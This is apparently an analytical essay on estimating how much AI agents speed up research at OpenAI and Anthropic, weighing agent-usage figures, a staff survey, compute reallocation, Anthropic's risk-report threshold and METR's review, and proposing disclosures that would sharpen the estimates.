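Use of agents rose much faster than any measure closer to output. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 a day in October. The agents' running time rose much less, from 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday to 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two reports may count running time slightly differently. Without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from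 23% in March, but researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over. Treating the 5.7 agent-workdays as 5.7 extra researchers would count failed tasks as finished work.

The November report also contains a survey result that is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If the remaining 60% with agents would do as well as the full team without them, having agents is equivalent to multiplying headcount by 1.67. Since 1.67 times as many people get less done than the same people working 1.67 times as fast, the uplift in Kwa's sense would be lower still. But the question was hypothetical, people may have named a loss they would readily accept rather than the largest they would tolerate, and a team that loses colleagues loses their knowledge as well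 as their hours. OpenAI's staff may also have been using their agents less effectively than Anthropic's. The result is no more reliable than other survey evidence, but any error would be in the opposite direction.

OpenAI also published a clear example of chips being reallocated within days. In August it restricted work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had accounted for roughly a quarter of the chips used for such experiments, and that total use fell by only about 2%. An outsider who assumed that the restriction had slowed research in proportion would have greatly overestimated its effect, although OpenAI's figures don't show whether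 the replacement experiments were as valuable.

### When a company knows more than it publishes

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a rounded figure. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not by a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That could have meant 1.3 or 1.9. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

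The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at that rate and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company apparently already had.

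METR's 1.9 doesn't show whether she is right, because its baseline is an average through October 2025, and AI may already have been helping by then. The policy instead uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Tadepalli's argument also affects the second condition. If extra experiment compute produced nearly as much of the acceleration as AI did, the part plausibly due to AI would be well below a doubling, unless Anthropic also credits AI with the gains from chips it bought because of AI.

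### The disclosures that would help most

The most useful disclosure would be each developer's experiment compute for every quarter since early 2024, with training runs listed separately. It would test Tadepalli's argument directly and could lower the implied uplift from 4–9 to 2–3. Developers could report the figures as multiples of a starting value, which would reveal little about their plans. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate compute, and gives a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A snapshot can't show growth, so outsiders would need the earlier quarters too. The check that Anthropic dropped would have compared capabilities with safety, and would have been less useful unless it also separated experiments from training.

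Dated scores for unreleased models on each test would come next, so that outsiders could fit the index themselves and see why adding other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, which roughly halves the implied uplift. Anthropic is unlikely to publish such scores quickly, because competitors would learn how good its next model is. It could release them six months late, or let several evaluators repeat METR's analysis under confidentiality. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from more than one organisation this kind of access.

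Randomised trials would give the most direct evidence on uplift. METR's pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much faster people worked with either model than without AI. A larger trial that used tasks from real research and included a group working without AI would measure the uplift that Kwa and Cotra had to infer. The best time to run such a trial is now, because researchers may soon forget how they worked without AI, which would make the comparison artificial.

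Developers could also publish how they divide research budgets between staff and compute, which would help estimate the labour exponent. Lowering that exponent from 0.55 to 0.3 raises Cotra's range from 3.5–7.4 to 10–39, so even a rough figure would be useful. Another count of merged code or agent hours would add the least, because both have been rising quickly and the disagreement is over how much research they produce.
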